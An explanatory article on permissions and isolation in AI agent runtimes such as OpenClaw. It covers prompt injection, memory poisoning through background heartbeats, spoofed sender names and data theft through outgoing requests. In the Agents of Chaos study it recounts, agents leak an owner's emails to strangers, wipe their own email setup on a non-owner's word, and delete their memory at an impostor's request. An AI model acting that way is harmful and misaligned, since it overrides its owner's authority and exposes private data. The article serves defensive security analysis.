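# Permissions and isolation in AI agent runtimes that share credentials and input channels

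## What is an agent runtime, and when is it one trust space?

An agent runtime is the software that connects a language model to the outside world. A language model alone takes in and produces text. The runtime collects text from chats, inboxes, files and web pages, feeds it to the model, and carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as sending an email or running a command. It also stores the conversation histories, the agent's notes and the credentials, which are the keys, passwords and tokens that other services accept as proof of the right to act.

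*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes local agents from the libraries that developers use to build agents. A developer who imports a library writes the surrounding application and decides its privileges. A local agent is a finished program that already includes the planning loop, the tools and access to the host machine, and it runs with the full privileges of the person who starts it.

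One such program is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people install on their own machines and reach through ordinary messaging apps. According to Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, it came out in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, and took its present name on 29 January. Within weeks, more than 100,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub had starred it.

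An agent often takes text from several sources while acting with a single set of credentials. Permissions determine which actions it can take, and isolation determines whether text from one source can trigger actions that the owner reserved for another source. If the runtime enforces no separation among a set of channels, tools and credentials, they form one trust space, and text that enters anywhere in it can lead to any action the credentials allow.

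### From message to effect

Suppose the owner of a small firm writes to the firm's assistant on Telegram: "Move Thursday's supplier call to Friday at ten."

The message enters through an input channel, which is any path by which text reaches the model, such as a chat account, an inbox, a fetched web page, a file or another agent. OpenClaw has a separate piece of code, a channel adapter, for each messaging platform. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, the adapter checks the sender against that channel's allowlist, works out which conversation the message belongs to, and hands the message to the Gateway. The Gateway, the hub of the system, is a single long-running process on each host that holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal, iMessage and the web chat, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*. Under the defaults described in OpenClaw's *Security*,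 most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and do not process the message.

The adapter picks out a session, which is a conversation with its own history. A short string called the session key identifies the session. For example, `agent:main:main` identifies the main conversation of the agent called "main". The Gateway processes the turns within a session one at a time, so two messages that arrive together do not interfere with each other.

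Next the runtime assembles the context window, which is all the text the model receives for one step. In OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, this consists of a base prompt, instructions from installed skills (add-on packages that extend what the agent can do), background files from the agent's workspace, and the session's history. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* stresses the importance of this step, since the model has no access to the owner's history or the list of available tools unless the runtime includes them in the context.

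The model then produces a reply or a tool call. A tool is a function that the model can call to read or change something outside itself, and a tool call is a structured request that names the tool and supplies its arguments. In this example, the request names the calendar tool and supplies the supplier call and Friday at ten as arguments. The model's output changes nothing until the runtime acts on it. OpenClaw first compares the arguments with the tool's declared format, which would catch a malformed date but doesn't check who made the request. It runs some tools, such as file reads and web fetches, inside its own process. It sends others to a node, a paired computer or phone that exposes commands for the shell, the camera, the screen or the device's location. For shell commands, the node also looks up the command in an allowlist and then looks for a recorded approval before running it.

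To change the calendar, the tool must present a credential to the calendar service. The runtime stores such credentials. According to *Secrets, storage, and logs*, OpenClaw keeps the WhatsApp login in a file under the user's home directory, the Telegram token in the configuration, the environment or a separate file, and model provider logins in the agent's own database. The calendar service accepts the credential and moves the event, as the owner wanted. The runtime adds the result to the session, the model writes a confirmation, and the adapter sends it back over Telegram.

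By the end of this path, the calendar service has received a valid token and a new meeting time. Only the runtime could have tracked whether the request began with the owner, a colleague or a sentence on a web page.

### OpenClaw's rule of one boundary per gateway

A trust boundary is a line where software outside the model checks what crosses and can refuse it. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* places one trust boundary around each gateway, for use by one operator or one team whose members trust each other. The project does not support mutually untrusted users on a shared gateway, and directs anyone hosting several organisations to run a separate gateway for each.

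Authentication, pairing and allowlists control who can message an agent. If the agent has tools, everyone who can message it shares its authority to use them. A colleague added to the team chat by the owner can ask for anything the owner can, unless the operator has configured narrower permissions. By default, commands also run on the host without an approval prompt, which OpenClaw presents as a deliberate convenience for a single trusted operator.

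Sessions in OpenClaw keep conversations apart but do not carry permissions. OpenClaw describes the session key as "a routing selector, not an authorization token". The key determines which history the runtime loads with a message, but has no effect on which tools the message can trigger. Two people in separate sessions can therefore trigger the same tools.

Sessions don't fully separate conversation histories. Each group chat gets its own session and each run of a scheduled job starts a new one, but under the defaults in OpenClaw's *Session management*, all direct messages share one session, whoever sends them. The same page warns that one person could then see another's private messages, and recommends a session per sender when several people write to one agent. According to OpenClaw's *The main session*, the shared session also receives compact notices of group chat activity, which the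 agent sees the next time it runs, and every new session includes a file of long-term memory. By default, any unsandboxed agent with tools can also list, read and search the sessions of every other agent on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. Operators can restrict all of this through configuration.

The project applies the rule consistently to reports from outside researchers. It closes reports that treat the session key as a failed permission check, or access across sessions as a breach of isolation between customers, because it never promised either protection. Someone misreads the design by treating these defaults as bugs or, with worse consequences, by giving a gateway to people who do not trust each other.

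Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the source code. In the local agents they studied, the prompt builder, tool dispatcher, memory writer and permission gate all run with the same privileges on the host, so no internal boundary keeps a fault in one from affecting the others. Tools that run in a container, a walled-off environment on the same machine, are a partial exception. OpenClaw offers this option through Docker. A container limits what commands can touch, but it applies those limits to every command inside it, regardless of who requested the command.

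A channel and a tool are in the same trust space if no software outside the model would block a call to the tool because of the channel that prompted it. An instruction in the prompt such as "only the owner may pay invoices" does not separate them, because only the model applies it.

### Principals, authority and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and thus as its unit of accountability. For an agent, the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Authority is the set of actions that a program or a request can bring about. The paper's glossary defines a "protection group" as a principal that several individuals may use, a term that fits a shared assistant well. When five colleagues use one assistant with one calendar token, the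 calendar service deals with a single principal, and its own records don't show which colleague made each request.

The article also lists least privilege among its design principles: every program and user should operate with the fewest privileges the job requires. The request to move a supplier call requires one permission on one calendar. An assistant that handles it but can also pay invoices and push code does not meet the principle, even if it behaves well.

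The surplus in that example is ambient authority, which a program has because it is running, no matter whose request it is serving. The program can use a right whenever an action needs it, without selecting that right or specifying on whose behalf it is acting.

A program in this position can become a confused deputy, which means that a party with less authority gets it to misuse its own authority. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

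Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Any customer could run it and name a file for its debugging output. Hardy and his colleagues wanted to know which language features people used, so they made the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To let it write there, they gave it a home files license, which allowed a program to write files in its home directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL.

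Then a customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system allowed it because the compiler held a license for SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing information, and Tymshare lost it.

Hardy focuses on how hard it was to find the faulty line of code. The code that wrote debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler a new permission for an unrelated purpose. Checking the file name would not have helped much, because customers had good reasons to name files in other directories, some had legitimate access to SYSX itself, and BILL was not the only sensitive file there. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler drawing authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the license it held, with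 no way to specify which one to use when opening a file.

Tymshare first added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities. With the customer's authority selected, the request to open BILL would have failed, as it should. But the fix did not generalise, because some applications needed more than two authorities and things other than files also needed protection.

Hardy's preferred remedy was to use capabilities instead of access control lists. An access control list records which principals may use an object. A program gives the object's name, and the system checks whether the program is on the list. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves whoever presents it has the right to use the object it names. With lists, a program can name a file without having the right to use it, so a customer with no right to BILL could supply its name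 and the compiler would supply the right. With capabilities, the customer would have to give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and could not name BILL as that file without a ticket for it. The compiler would use its own ticket for STAT only to write statistics. Hardy adds that capability systems came out smaller than comparable list-based ones, though he was then senior architect at the firm behind KeyKOS, an operating system built on capabilities.

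A calendar token in an agent runtime is like a ticket to the calendar service, which accepts it from whoever presents it. Inside the runtime, the token works as ambient authority, because any request that leads to a calendar call can draw on it. Sometimes a request can use the token without going through the calendar tool. OpenClaw warns that an agent with file or shell tools can read any plaintext credential stored on disk in a path it can reach, even if the runtime's interfaces hide that credential.

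### Prompt injection

An attacker can do to an agent with only a piece of text what Hardy's customer did with only a file name. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow instructions its principal did not give. For example, a sentence in a supplier's email that tells the assistant to forward the last ten invoices to a new address is an attempt at prompt injection. The attempt succeeds if the model then produces the tool call.

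The attacker does not need an account on any chat channel. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* notes that even when only the owner can message the agent, search results, web pages, emails, attachments and pasted logs can all carry hostile instructions. An allowlist of senders does not block these instructions, because the sender is the owner, asking an ordinary question about a document that somebody else wrote.

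Many failures involve no prompt injection. OpenClaw describes most failures as cases in which "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." Suppose a colleague whom the owner admitted to the team chat asks the assistant to pay an invoice, and it does. A model that recognised every injection would still have made the payment, because the fault is that the colleague could make payments through the assistant.

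### A small firm's assistant

The firm whose owner moved the supplier call can serve as a worked example. Its assistant has four input channels: the owner's private chat, a team chat, a support inbox that any stranger can write to, and the web pages the assistant fetches. Its six tools search the firm's files, run shell commands, send email, push code to the firm's repository, change the calendar and pay invoices. One runtime holds the credentials for all six tools.

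The owner has a clear idea of what each channel should be able to set off:

| Input channel | Search files | Run shell commands | Send email | Push code | Change calendar | Pay invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's private chat | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Team chat | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Support inbox | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Fetched web pages | no | no | no | no | no | no |

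Four channels and six tools make 24 pairs. The owner intends to allow 10 of them: six for the private chat, three for the team chat, one for the support inbox and none for web pages. The assistant can still read web pages. If the owner asks it to look up a supplier's opening hours and add them to the calendar, permission to change the calendar comes from the owner's chat, and the page provides only the hours.

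The owner does not want the remaining 14 pairs, though some are much more serious than others. A team member sending an email through the assistant is a minor problem, but a stranger paying an invoice through the support inbox could cost the firm a month's revenue. The table is also less specific than the owner's wishes. The support inbox has the right to send email because the assistant should answer customers. The owner surely intends it to reply only to the person who wrote, but the "yes" in that cell allows a message to anyone.

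## How can a message on any channel set off any action?

The owner of the small firm wants to allow 10 of the 24 pairs of channel and tool. A single runtime with one set of credentials allows all 24, for two reasons. It doesn't keep track of which source wrote each part of the text the model reads, and it attaches the same credentials to every tool call, regardless of what each requester is authorized to do.

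### How the origin of text is lost

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model's input grows while an agent works. The runtime starts a list with the assembled context and the new message, and sends it to the model. It appends the model's output, carries out any tool call in that output, appends the result, and sends the longer list back. It repeats this until the model finishes the task or reaches a limit on steps.

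Suppose the owner asks the assistant for a supplier's opening hours. After one round, the list contains the operator's instructions, some notes from the team chat, the owner's question and a web page by a stranger. The model processes all of it as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot reliably weigh instructions by their source, because everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens."

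The model does receive some information about where text came from. The services that run models label each message with a role, such as "user" or "assistant", and OpenClaw wraps external content in markers that identify it as untrusted. The model may well take these markers into account, but nothing outside it checks whether a later tool call resulted from the text inside them. Some self-hosted model servers also convert certain strings in ordinary text into the control codes that begin a new role, so an attacker could make text on a web page appear to come from the operator. OpenClaw prevents this by removing those strings from external content.

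Sometimes the runtime itself applies the wrong label. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a flaw in the OpenClaw feature that lets one session message another. Model services expect turns to alternate between user and assistant, so the runtime stored the message under the "user" role, with nothing to distinguish it from the owner's own messages. The fix records whether a message came from an outside user, another session or the system, and adds a short note before messages from other sessions. In another case, the runtime copied a Slack channel's metadata into the system prompt, so anyone who could edit the metadata could write in the part of the prompt meant for the operator.

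### One set of credentials for every call

A tool call to pay an invoice looks the same whether the request came from the owner or from a stranger's email, and the runtime attaches the same payment credential in both cases.

An operating system's kernel, its privileged core, enforces limits on a program however the program behaves. According to Pirch and colleagues, many agents have no equivalent. These agents are also in a worse position than Hardy's compiler at Tymshare, because the compiler ran for one known customer at a time, while a single step of an agent can mix text from several people.

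Fixing one of the two losses helps only partly. If the runtime could reliably identify which channel prompted a call, it could check the owner's table and refuse unwanted calls, even with all the credentials in one place. If it instead chose credentials by the channel that started the turn, a support email could trigger only the email tool. But this wouldn't always limit a web page, because the assistant reads it during someone else's turn, and if that person is the owner, all six tools are available.

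### Twenty-four pairs where the owner wanted ten

Call a tool reachable from a channel if the two are in the same trust space. Write *I(c)* for the set of tools the owner intends for channel *c*, and *R(c)* for the set reachable from it. To serve all its channels, the runtime has to hold every tool that any of them needs. In one trust space, every channel can use everything the runtime holds, so for each channel

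*R(c)* = *I*(owner's chat) ∪ *I*(team chat) ∪ *I*(support inbox) ∪ *I*(web pages).

For the firm, this union contains all six tools. The owner granted invoice payments only to the private chat, but this made them available to every channel.

| Input channel | Intended | Reachable | Excess | Tools in excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's private chat | 6 | 6 | 0 | none |
| Team chat | 3 | 6 | 3 | shell, email, payment |
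| Support inbox | 1 | 6 | 5 | file search, shell, code, calendar, payment |
| Fetched web pages | 0 | 6 | 6 | all six |
| Total | 10 | 24 | 14 | |

The excess grows with each added tool or channel. A seventh tool for the owner only would add one wanted pair and three unwanted ones. A contact form on the firm's website, with permission only to send email, would add one wanted pair and five unwanted.

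The three shell pairs are the most dangerous of the 14, because shell commands can read stored credentials, so a channel that reaches the shell may gain most of the other tools as well. Payment from the support inbox or a web page comes next, because it takes one call and the money may not be recoverable. Code pushed at a stranger's request is nearly as bad if the firm's customers run that code. File search from the inbox would let a stranger obtain the firm's documents by asking for them, because the inbox already has permission to send email. An unwanted calendar change is mostly a nuisance.

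Reachability doesn't determine how often an attack works, since the model may refuse. OpenClaw cites a public contest from 2026 with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios, which counted an attack as successful only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both older models. But a stranger can send any number of emails to a support inbox. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, 200 attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success. OpenClaw adds that people who adapt their attacks have beaten state-of-the-art defences more than 80% of the time.

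Pirch and colleagues tested how well the runtimes themselves stop attacks in four agents: OpenClaw, the security-focused IronClaw, the small Nanobot, and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container. Each ran on its own virtual machine, which the researchers reset before every test. They monitored the operating system for the attacker's intended effect, such as a write to a protected file, and counted an attack as successful if it worked within three trials.

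All 16 attacks worked on OpenClaw, and seven worked on IronClaw. Two attacks worked on all four agents. One read another user's data, and the other sent messages to people the attacker had no permission to contact. In both, the attacker could already message the agent. The messaging result is consistent with OpenClaw's documentation, since an agent with the message tool can by default send across conversations and channel providers.

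The researchers mostly used recommended default settings, so a careful operator could be better protected. They ran the main tests on one open-weight model, Qwen3.5, and repeated the IronClaw scenarios with two other models. Most attacks still worked, some after changes to the prompt, but with GPT-5.5 the attempt to steal another user's data did not succeed within the token budget. The runtime was the same, so that difference came from the model's behaviour.

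### Paths between separate conversations

Giving each channel its own conversation would not remove the unwanted pairs of channel and action, because sessions do not carry permissions. OpenClaw's Gmail integration, for example, starts a new session for each email but leaves the agent's tools and workspace permissions unchanged.

The owner might therefore go further and remove every tool except email from the support conversation. That blocks the direct route from the inbox to the payment tool. An indirect route remains if text from the inbox can end up somewhere that is later read into a conversation that has access to the payment tool.

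The agent's memory is the most obvious such place. The agent can edit its long-term notes and standing instructions with its ordinary file tools, so a sentence from one conversation can become part of the system prompt in the next. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) criticises OpenClaw for storing web text, user commands and skill output in the same way, without recording how much to trust each or setting an expiry date. Palo Alto Networks sells security products and reports no experiment. Pirch and colleagues did run one, in which a malicious skill could write directly into the agent's memory on OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. The test did not apply to IronClaw.

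Other files and caches work the same way. If the agent saves a customer's attachment from the support conversation in a shared folder, the owner's file search may return it the next day among the firm's own documents. Tools also leave intermediate results behind, and in the same three agents, one skill could read another skill's private log.

Conversations that share a browser profile share account access as well as text, because the profile holds cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in to a website. If the owner logged in to the firm's bank through the assistant's browser, a later task that began with a stranger's email could open the bank's site logged in as the owner. Removing the payment tool from the support conversation would not prevent this if that conversation could still use the browser.

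A message can lead the agent to schedule a job for the following week, when the original conversation is no longer open. Unless the runtime stored the requester's permissions with the job, it can apply only the agent's own.

Sessions can also contact each other directly. By default, OpenClaw lets any unsandboxed agent with tools send messages to every other agent's sessions. A support agent with no payment tool could ask the owner's agent to make a payment. The repair to the "user" label marks the request as coming from another session, but the receiving model still decides what to do with it. An operator who wants a firm limit has to restrict which agents may contact each other, or switch the feature off.

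### An email on Monday and a payment on Tuesday

Many agents check for new information when nobody is talking to them. OpenClaw calls this check a heartbeat. At regular intervals, the runtime wakes the agent, which reads its list of background tasks and may look at email, news feeds or message channels. By default, the heartbeat runs in the same session as the owner's conversation. If the agent finds nothing that needs attention, it returns a short code and the runtime shows the owner nothing.

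Suppose on Monday a stranger writes to the firm's support inbox, claims to represent a regular supplier, and gives a new bank account for future invoices. The heartbeat reads the email and finds nothing urgent, but the text is now in the session's history. When that history grows too long, the runtime summarises older turns, and before doing so it may use a model to pick out facts worth keeping. The model saves the new account number as the supplier's in the long-term notes. On Tuesday, a fresh session loads those notes, the owner asks the assistant to pay the supplier, and the money goes to the stranger.

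The owner was authorized to request that payment, so a check on Tuesday's channel would have allowed it. The email only had to contain a false statement that would stay in the agent's memory without its source. It did not need to contain an instruction to the model.

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this sequence with false information about software security, finance and academic references. The study used a private copy of Moltbook, a social network whose users are mostly AI agents, to control what the agents read without exposing real agents to the false information. False posts read during a heartbeat misled the agent later in the same session in up to 61% of cases, and apparent agreement among many other users was the strongest influence. Ordinary memory saving copied the false information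 into long-term memory in up to 91% of cases. The false information influenced the agent's behaviour in new sessions in up to 76% of cases.

These are the highest rates across the conditions tested, and they come from one version of OpenClaw, dated 24 January 2026. The experiments measured the agent's answers and choices on such topics, so they are stronger evidence that a stranger's text can reach a later session than that the fraud in the firm's example would work. Still, some false information carried over into new sessions even when the researchers mixed it with harmless posts and the runtime removed part of the history.

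In February, a contributor proposed a change to OpenClaw that would delete uneventful heartbeat turns from the session's record. Zhang and colleagues argue that the main risk would remain, because the agent would still read outside material in the session it uses to answer the owner.

The delay also makes the mistake harder for the owner to notice. When the owner asks the agent to search the web, the answer may include a link the owner can check. Once the agent has saved a note to memory, it can later present the same claim as prior knowledge.

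### Why a list of approved senders is not enough

An allowlist specifies whose messages may start the agent. It works only if the runtime can identify the sender, and OpenClaw has repeatedly failed to do this.

Suwansathit and colleagues, at Texas A&M University, collected the 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. An advisory is a notice that describes a flaw and usually its repair. The researchers sorted the advisories by the part of the system that contained the flaw and the stage of an attack where it would be useful. They also compared the code before and after selected repairs.

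The channel interface, where outside messages enter, accounted for 119 advisories, or 25.3%. Only the Gateway's connection layer had more, with 121. The researchers trace the channel flaws to a recurring mistake in which adapters decided who could use the agent by checking names that users can change.

Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, gives every user a permanent identifier and a display name that the user can edit. OpenClaw's adapter accepted a sender if either one matched an entry the owner had approved. If the owner approved "alice", any other user could change their display name to "alice" and pass the check. Telegram users have a permanent number and an optional username. If an approved person gave up their username, a stranger could claim it and pass the check with no change to the owner's settings. OpenClaw's developers had written a test to confirm that matching by Telegram username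 worked. When they fixed the flaw, they changed the test to confirm that a username match was rejected.

It is less clear how many of the 119 advisories this mistake explains. The paper's finer breakdown covers the 35 channel advisories in an earlier February set of 190. Changeable names were the largest group, with 13 advisories (37%). Another 10 involved failures to verify that a message came from the chat platform, and 12 involved leaked credentials or outside content that reached the agent.

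The counts also depend on what OpenClaw accepts as a flaw. Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the context window, where prompt injection happens. But OpenClaw closes reports of prompt injection unless the injection also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox, so the low figure is poor evidence that the context window is safe.

The name problem continued after the study. IANS's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026) reports that the security engineer Philip Garabandic found five more such flaws with an AI-driven analysis tool. The developers had quickly fixed the mistake in the Telegram adapter, but it remained in the adapters for Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams. Public vulnerability databases record several of these cases. OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026) rates the severity of the Discord flaw at 8.6 out of 10 and lists it as fixed in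 version 2026.5.7. OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* covers Slack, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-53857* (2026) covers Zalo, a Vietnamese messaging app.

Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the repetition to OpenClaw's developers writing each adapter separately, with no shared code for identifying senders. They recommend one shared function that accepts only permanent identifiers, which they estimate would have prevented all 13 flaws in their breakdown. Even with permanent identifiers, a sender can get too much access if the runtime applies an approval where it wasn't meant to apply. According to GitLab, OpenClaw's iMessage adapter once treated people approved for private messages as approved for group chats too.

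Even perfect identification of senders would not cover text that an approved sender passes on from someone else, such as a customer's complaint. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes one group of settings that controls who can trigger the agent and a separate setting that controls which surrounding text reaches the model, such as quoted messages and earlier posts in a thread. By default, all of this text is included. An operator can limit it to text from approved senders, but this doesn't help when an approved sender pastes someone else's words into a new message. The platform then correctly reports who sent the message, but the runtime has no record of who originally wrote the words.

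### Three conditions for data theft

Willison's test for whether an attacker could use an agent to steal data has three conditions: the agent can access private data, it reads content that an attacker can influence, and it can send information out. If all three hold, the attacker can put instructions in that content for the agent to find the data and send it. Willison supports this claim with a long list of cases in commercial products. In one, a GitHub connector met all three conditions by itself, because it could read public issues written by strangers, open private code and publish the result.

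The firm's assistant can read private data through file search, receives text from strangers through the support inbox and web pages, and can send information out by email. The owner's permission table was meant to let the support inbox send email but not search files. In a single trust space that restriction has no effect, so a customer's email can prompt the assistant to find a contract and attach it to the reply.

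Enforcing the table according to who starts the turn would protect the support inbox but not the owner's private chat. That chat is allowed to search files and send email, and it also brings in web pages whenever the owner asks for them. It therefore meets all three conditions through permissions the owner intended, and a malicious page could use those permissions during a routine request.

Removing the email tool would not be enough either. If the assistant can fetch any web address, an attacker can ask it to request an address on the attacker's server with the stolen text appended. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, and links that a user might click, as possible ways for data to leave. In the tests by Pirch and colleagues, OpenClaw, IronClaw and Nanobot all fetched arbitrary addresses, while NemoClaw blocked the attempt. To remove the third condition, the firm would have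 to restrict every outgoing route, including web requests made by shell commands.

Willison's test covers data theft but not other kinds of harm. A stranger can get the assistant to pay a false invoice, push faulty code or delete documents without reading private files or receiving any data. An agent that doesn't meet the test's conditions can still take actions that its owner would never have allowed.

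Palo Alto Networks proposes persistent memory as a fourth element. Theft can happen within one conversation, but memory lets the conditions for it be met across several. The assistant might read a stranger's text on Monday in a conversation with no access to private files, save part of it, and act on it on Tuesday in a conversation that has both file search and email. Each conversation could pass the test on its own, so the owner has to apply the test to all the conversations that share a memory together.

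## What has gone wrong in systems built this way?

The small firm's assistant is invented, but two events in February 2026 involved real agents with similar arrangements. In one, researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead OpenClaw agents they had set up for the purpose. In the other, an outsider published an unauthorised version of Cline, a popular coding assistant. Eight days earlier, a security researcher had publicly described how a stranger could reach Cline's publishing tokens through an agent that sorted bug reports.

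### Twenty researchers and six agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with six OpenClaw agents on two Discord servers. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, and memory files that persisted between conversations. The researchers gave the agents unrestricted shell access, in some cases with administrator rights, and set no limits on their tools.

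Each agent had an owner, the person who configured it and controlled its machine. Twenty AI researchers wrote to the agents over Discord and email, and the organisers encouraged them to break things. Most of the attacks came from non-owners, who could message an agent but had no authority to administer it. The setup did not give non-owners fewer tools than owners, so whether a request succeeded depended on how the model responded.

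Shapira and colleagues count at least ten significant security breaches. This count is not a failure rate, because participants chose their own attacks and the study's stated aim was to show that such failures exist, which takes only one example of each.

### Requests from people other than the owner

One researcher asked Doug and Mira, two agents owned by a colleague, to run shell commands, list and transfer files, and disclose the files' contents. The agents did most of what was asked, including some tasks with no evident purpose, but refused to hand over their configuration files. When another non-owner asked Doug to arrange a meeting with its owner, Doug refused but disclosed the owner's private email address in the same exchange.

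The largest disclosure came from Ash. A researcher had sent Ash an email that arrived empty, and he followed up on Discord. He rejected each remedy Ash suggested, accused it of a breach of privacy and said time was running out. He then asked for a table of every email since the previous day, saying it would be quicker to search the list himself. Ash sent him the sender, subject and message number of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the text as well, Ash sent the contents of nine emails unrelated to him.

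In this attack, the researcher used no hidden instructions and asked for the emails under his own name, with a story about why he needed them. Neither the model's context nor the runtime contained a rule reserving the mailbox for the owner.

In one test, the wording of a request changed whether Jarvis disclosed private data. The researchers planted a Social Security number, bank details and medical information in the mailbox of a fictional owner. Jarvis refused to give a non-owner the Social Security number from one of the emails, but when he asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it with the number, bank account and medical details. A permission check on the mailbox would have given the same answer to both requests, because it would have depended on who was asking.

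Non-owners could also damage or use up the owner's resources. On 7 February, a researcher who had emailed Ash a made-up password wanted the email deleted. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails and eventually proposed resetting its whole email setup. It asked the researcher, not the owner, for confirmation. Ash then wiped the email software on its own machine and reported that the password was gone. The owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website and had to reinstall the software by hand.

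In another test, a non-owner sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the email server stopped working after the tenth. A different non-owner told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages, which they did for about an hour at the owner's expense. When asked to monitor a file, Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition.

The owner could regain control once he noticed a problem. A researcher complained that Ash had named him in a public post and kept pressing for concessions until Ash had deleted researchers' names from its memory and agreed to leave the server. More than an hour after Ash first agreed to go, the owner wrote that the server was Ash's and that Ash should remove anyone who wanted it gone. Ash immediately agreed to stay. It followed the owner's instructions over the researcher's, but the setup didn't require it to check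 with the owner before deleting anything.

### An impostor in a new channel

On 10 February, a researcher repeatedly asked the agent Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and told him that such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed his Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash compared the account's permanent user ID with the owner's, found that they differed, and refused again.

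The researcher then opened a new private channel with Ash, keeping the false name. The earlier refusals were in another conversation, so nothing in the new one showed that this "Chris" had already failed a check. Ash accepted him based on the name and the tone of his messages. It then carried out his requests to shut down and to delete the files holding its memory, tool settings, persona and records of past interactions. The researcher also renamed the agent and gave himself administrative access by changing its instructions.

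The separation between the two conversations helped the attacker because the warning signs stayed in the old session, while the new session still had access to the same shell and files. Separate sessions would have been safer if they had also had separate permissions, so that a new private channel started without permission to delete anything.

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions. This would probably have stopped the attack, because Ash had made the right comparison in the first channel. But the model would still have to make the comparison each time, and the agents could edit their instruction file. It would be more reliable for the runtime to compare the ID before allowing a privileged action, whatever name or explanation the requester gave.

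### What the agents resisted

The paper includes five case studies of failed attacks: an instruction broadcast to several agents, a request for help forging email, an attempt to tamper with data, an attempt at social engineering, and the suspicious request for configuration files, which the agents coordinated about. Agents also refused some requests during the successful attacks, as when Ash detected the false "Chris" in the first channel. Ash also refused to delete its whole memory file, even when another agent argued that it could safely do so.

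These refusals show that the models could sometimes distinguish an owner from a stranger and an ordinary request from a harmful one. But the same agent could refuse a request and then grant it when the wording or the channel changed, so the refusals were not a substitute for permissions. The cases also can't be used to compare Kimi with Claude, because participants did not put the same requests to both.

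The published record is unusually easy to check because the researchers put the Discord conversations online. Bau Lab's *Suggestions*, a page on the study's website, lists corrections proposed after comparing the paper with the logs, and has a category for claims that are inconsistent with the logs. Details of individual cases may therefore change.

### Did the researchers test the wrong thing?

Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, has objected to this kind of test. He gave a talk when the project was five months old, which the conference organiser summarised in AI Engineer's *State of the Claw* (2026). According to that summary, he disputed demonstrations that ignore OpenClaw's recommendations or deliberately expand an agent's privileges, and argued that security evaluations should disclose the configuration behind their results. The organiser's summary does not name the study, but according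 to a separate automatic summary, Video Highlight's *State of the Claw*, he criticised *Agents of Chaos* by name.

Steinberger recommends that a personal agent accept instructions only from its owner, that an agent in a group chat run in a sandbox, and that a team's agent have access only to what the whole team is allowed to know. He closed about 20 bug reports on the same grounds, according to *OpenClaw Is Not A Bus*, a newsletter from MyClaw, which sells OpenClaw hosting.

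An anonymous website, OpenClaw Report, attributes two more objections to Steinberger and fellow maintainer Vignesh. One is that the study did not compare OpenClaw with similar systems. The other is that the researchers created the vulnerability themselves by connecting the agents to Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. The site quotes Vignesh as calling the approach "pretty disingenuous". The site is a second-hand source and openly sides with the maintainers.

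In the current web version of the paper, the researchers concede that their setup, which they call a "homebrewed multi-agent & multi-user system", did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations. They also say that the unrestricted shell access departed from the default settings. The setup section of the February version contains neither statement, although it does disclose the shell access and the administrator rights. Steinberger's complaint about disclosure therefore had some basis. The rule of one trust boundary per gateway was public at about the same time, since it already appears in a copy of OpenClaw's security page from 26 February, four days after the last date on the study's timeline.

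The objection is a good answer to the claim that the study proves OpenClaw defective, since the project never promised to isolate people who share a gateway from each other. The study also doesn't show that a personal assistant with one user and the recommended settings would fail in the same ways. Most of the attackers wrote in Discord channels where the agents would take instructions from them, which is access a careful owner would not have allowed.

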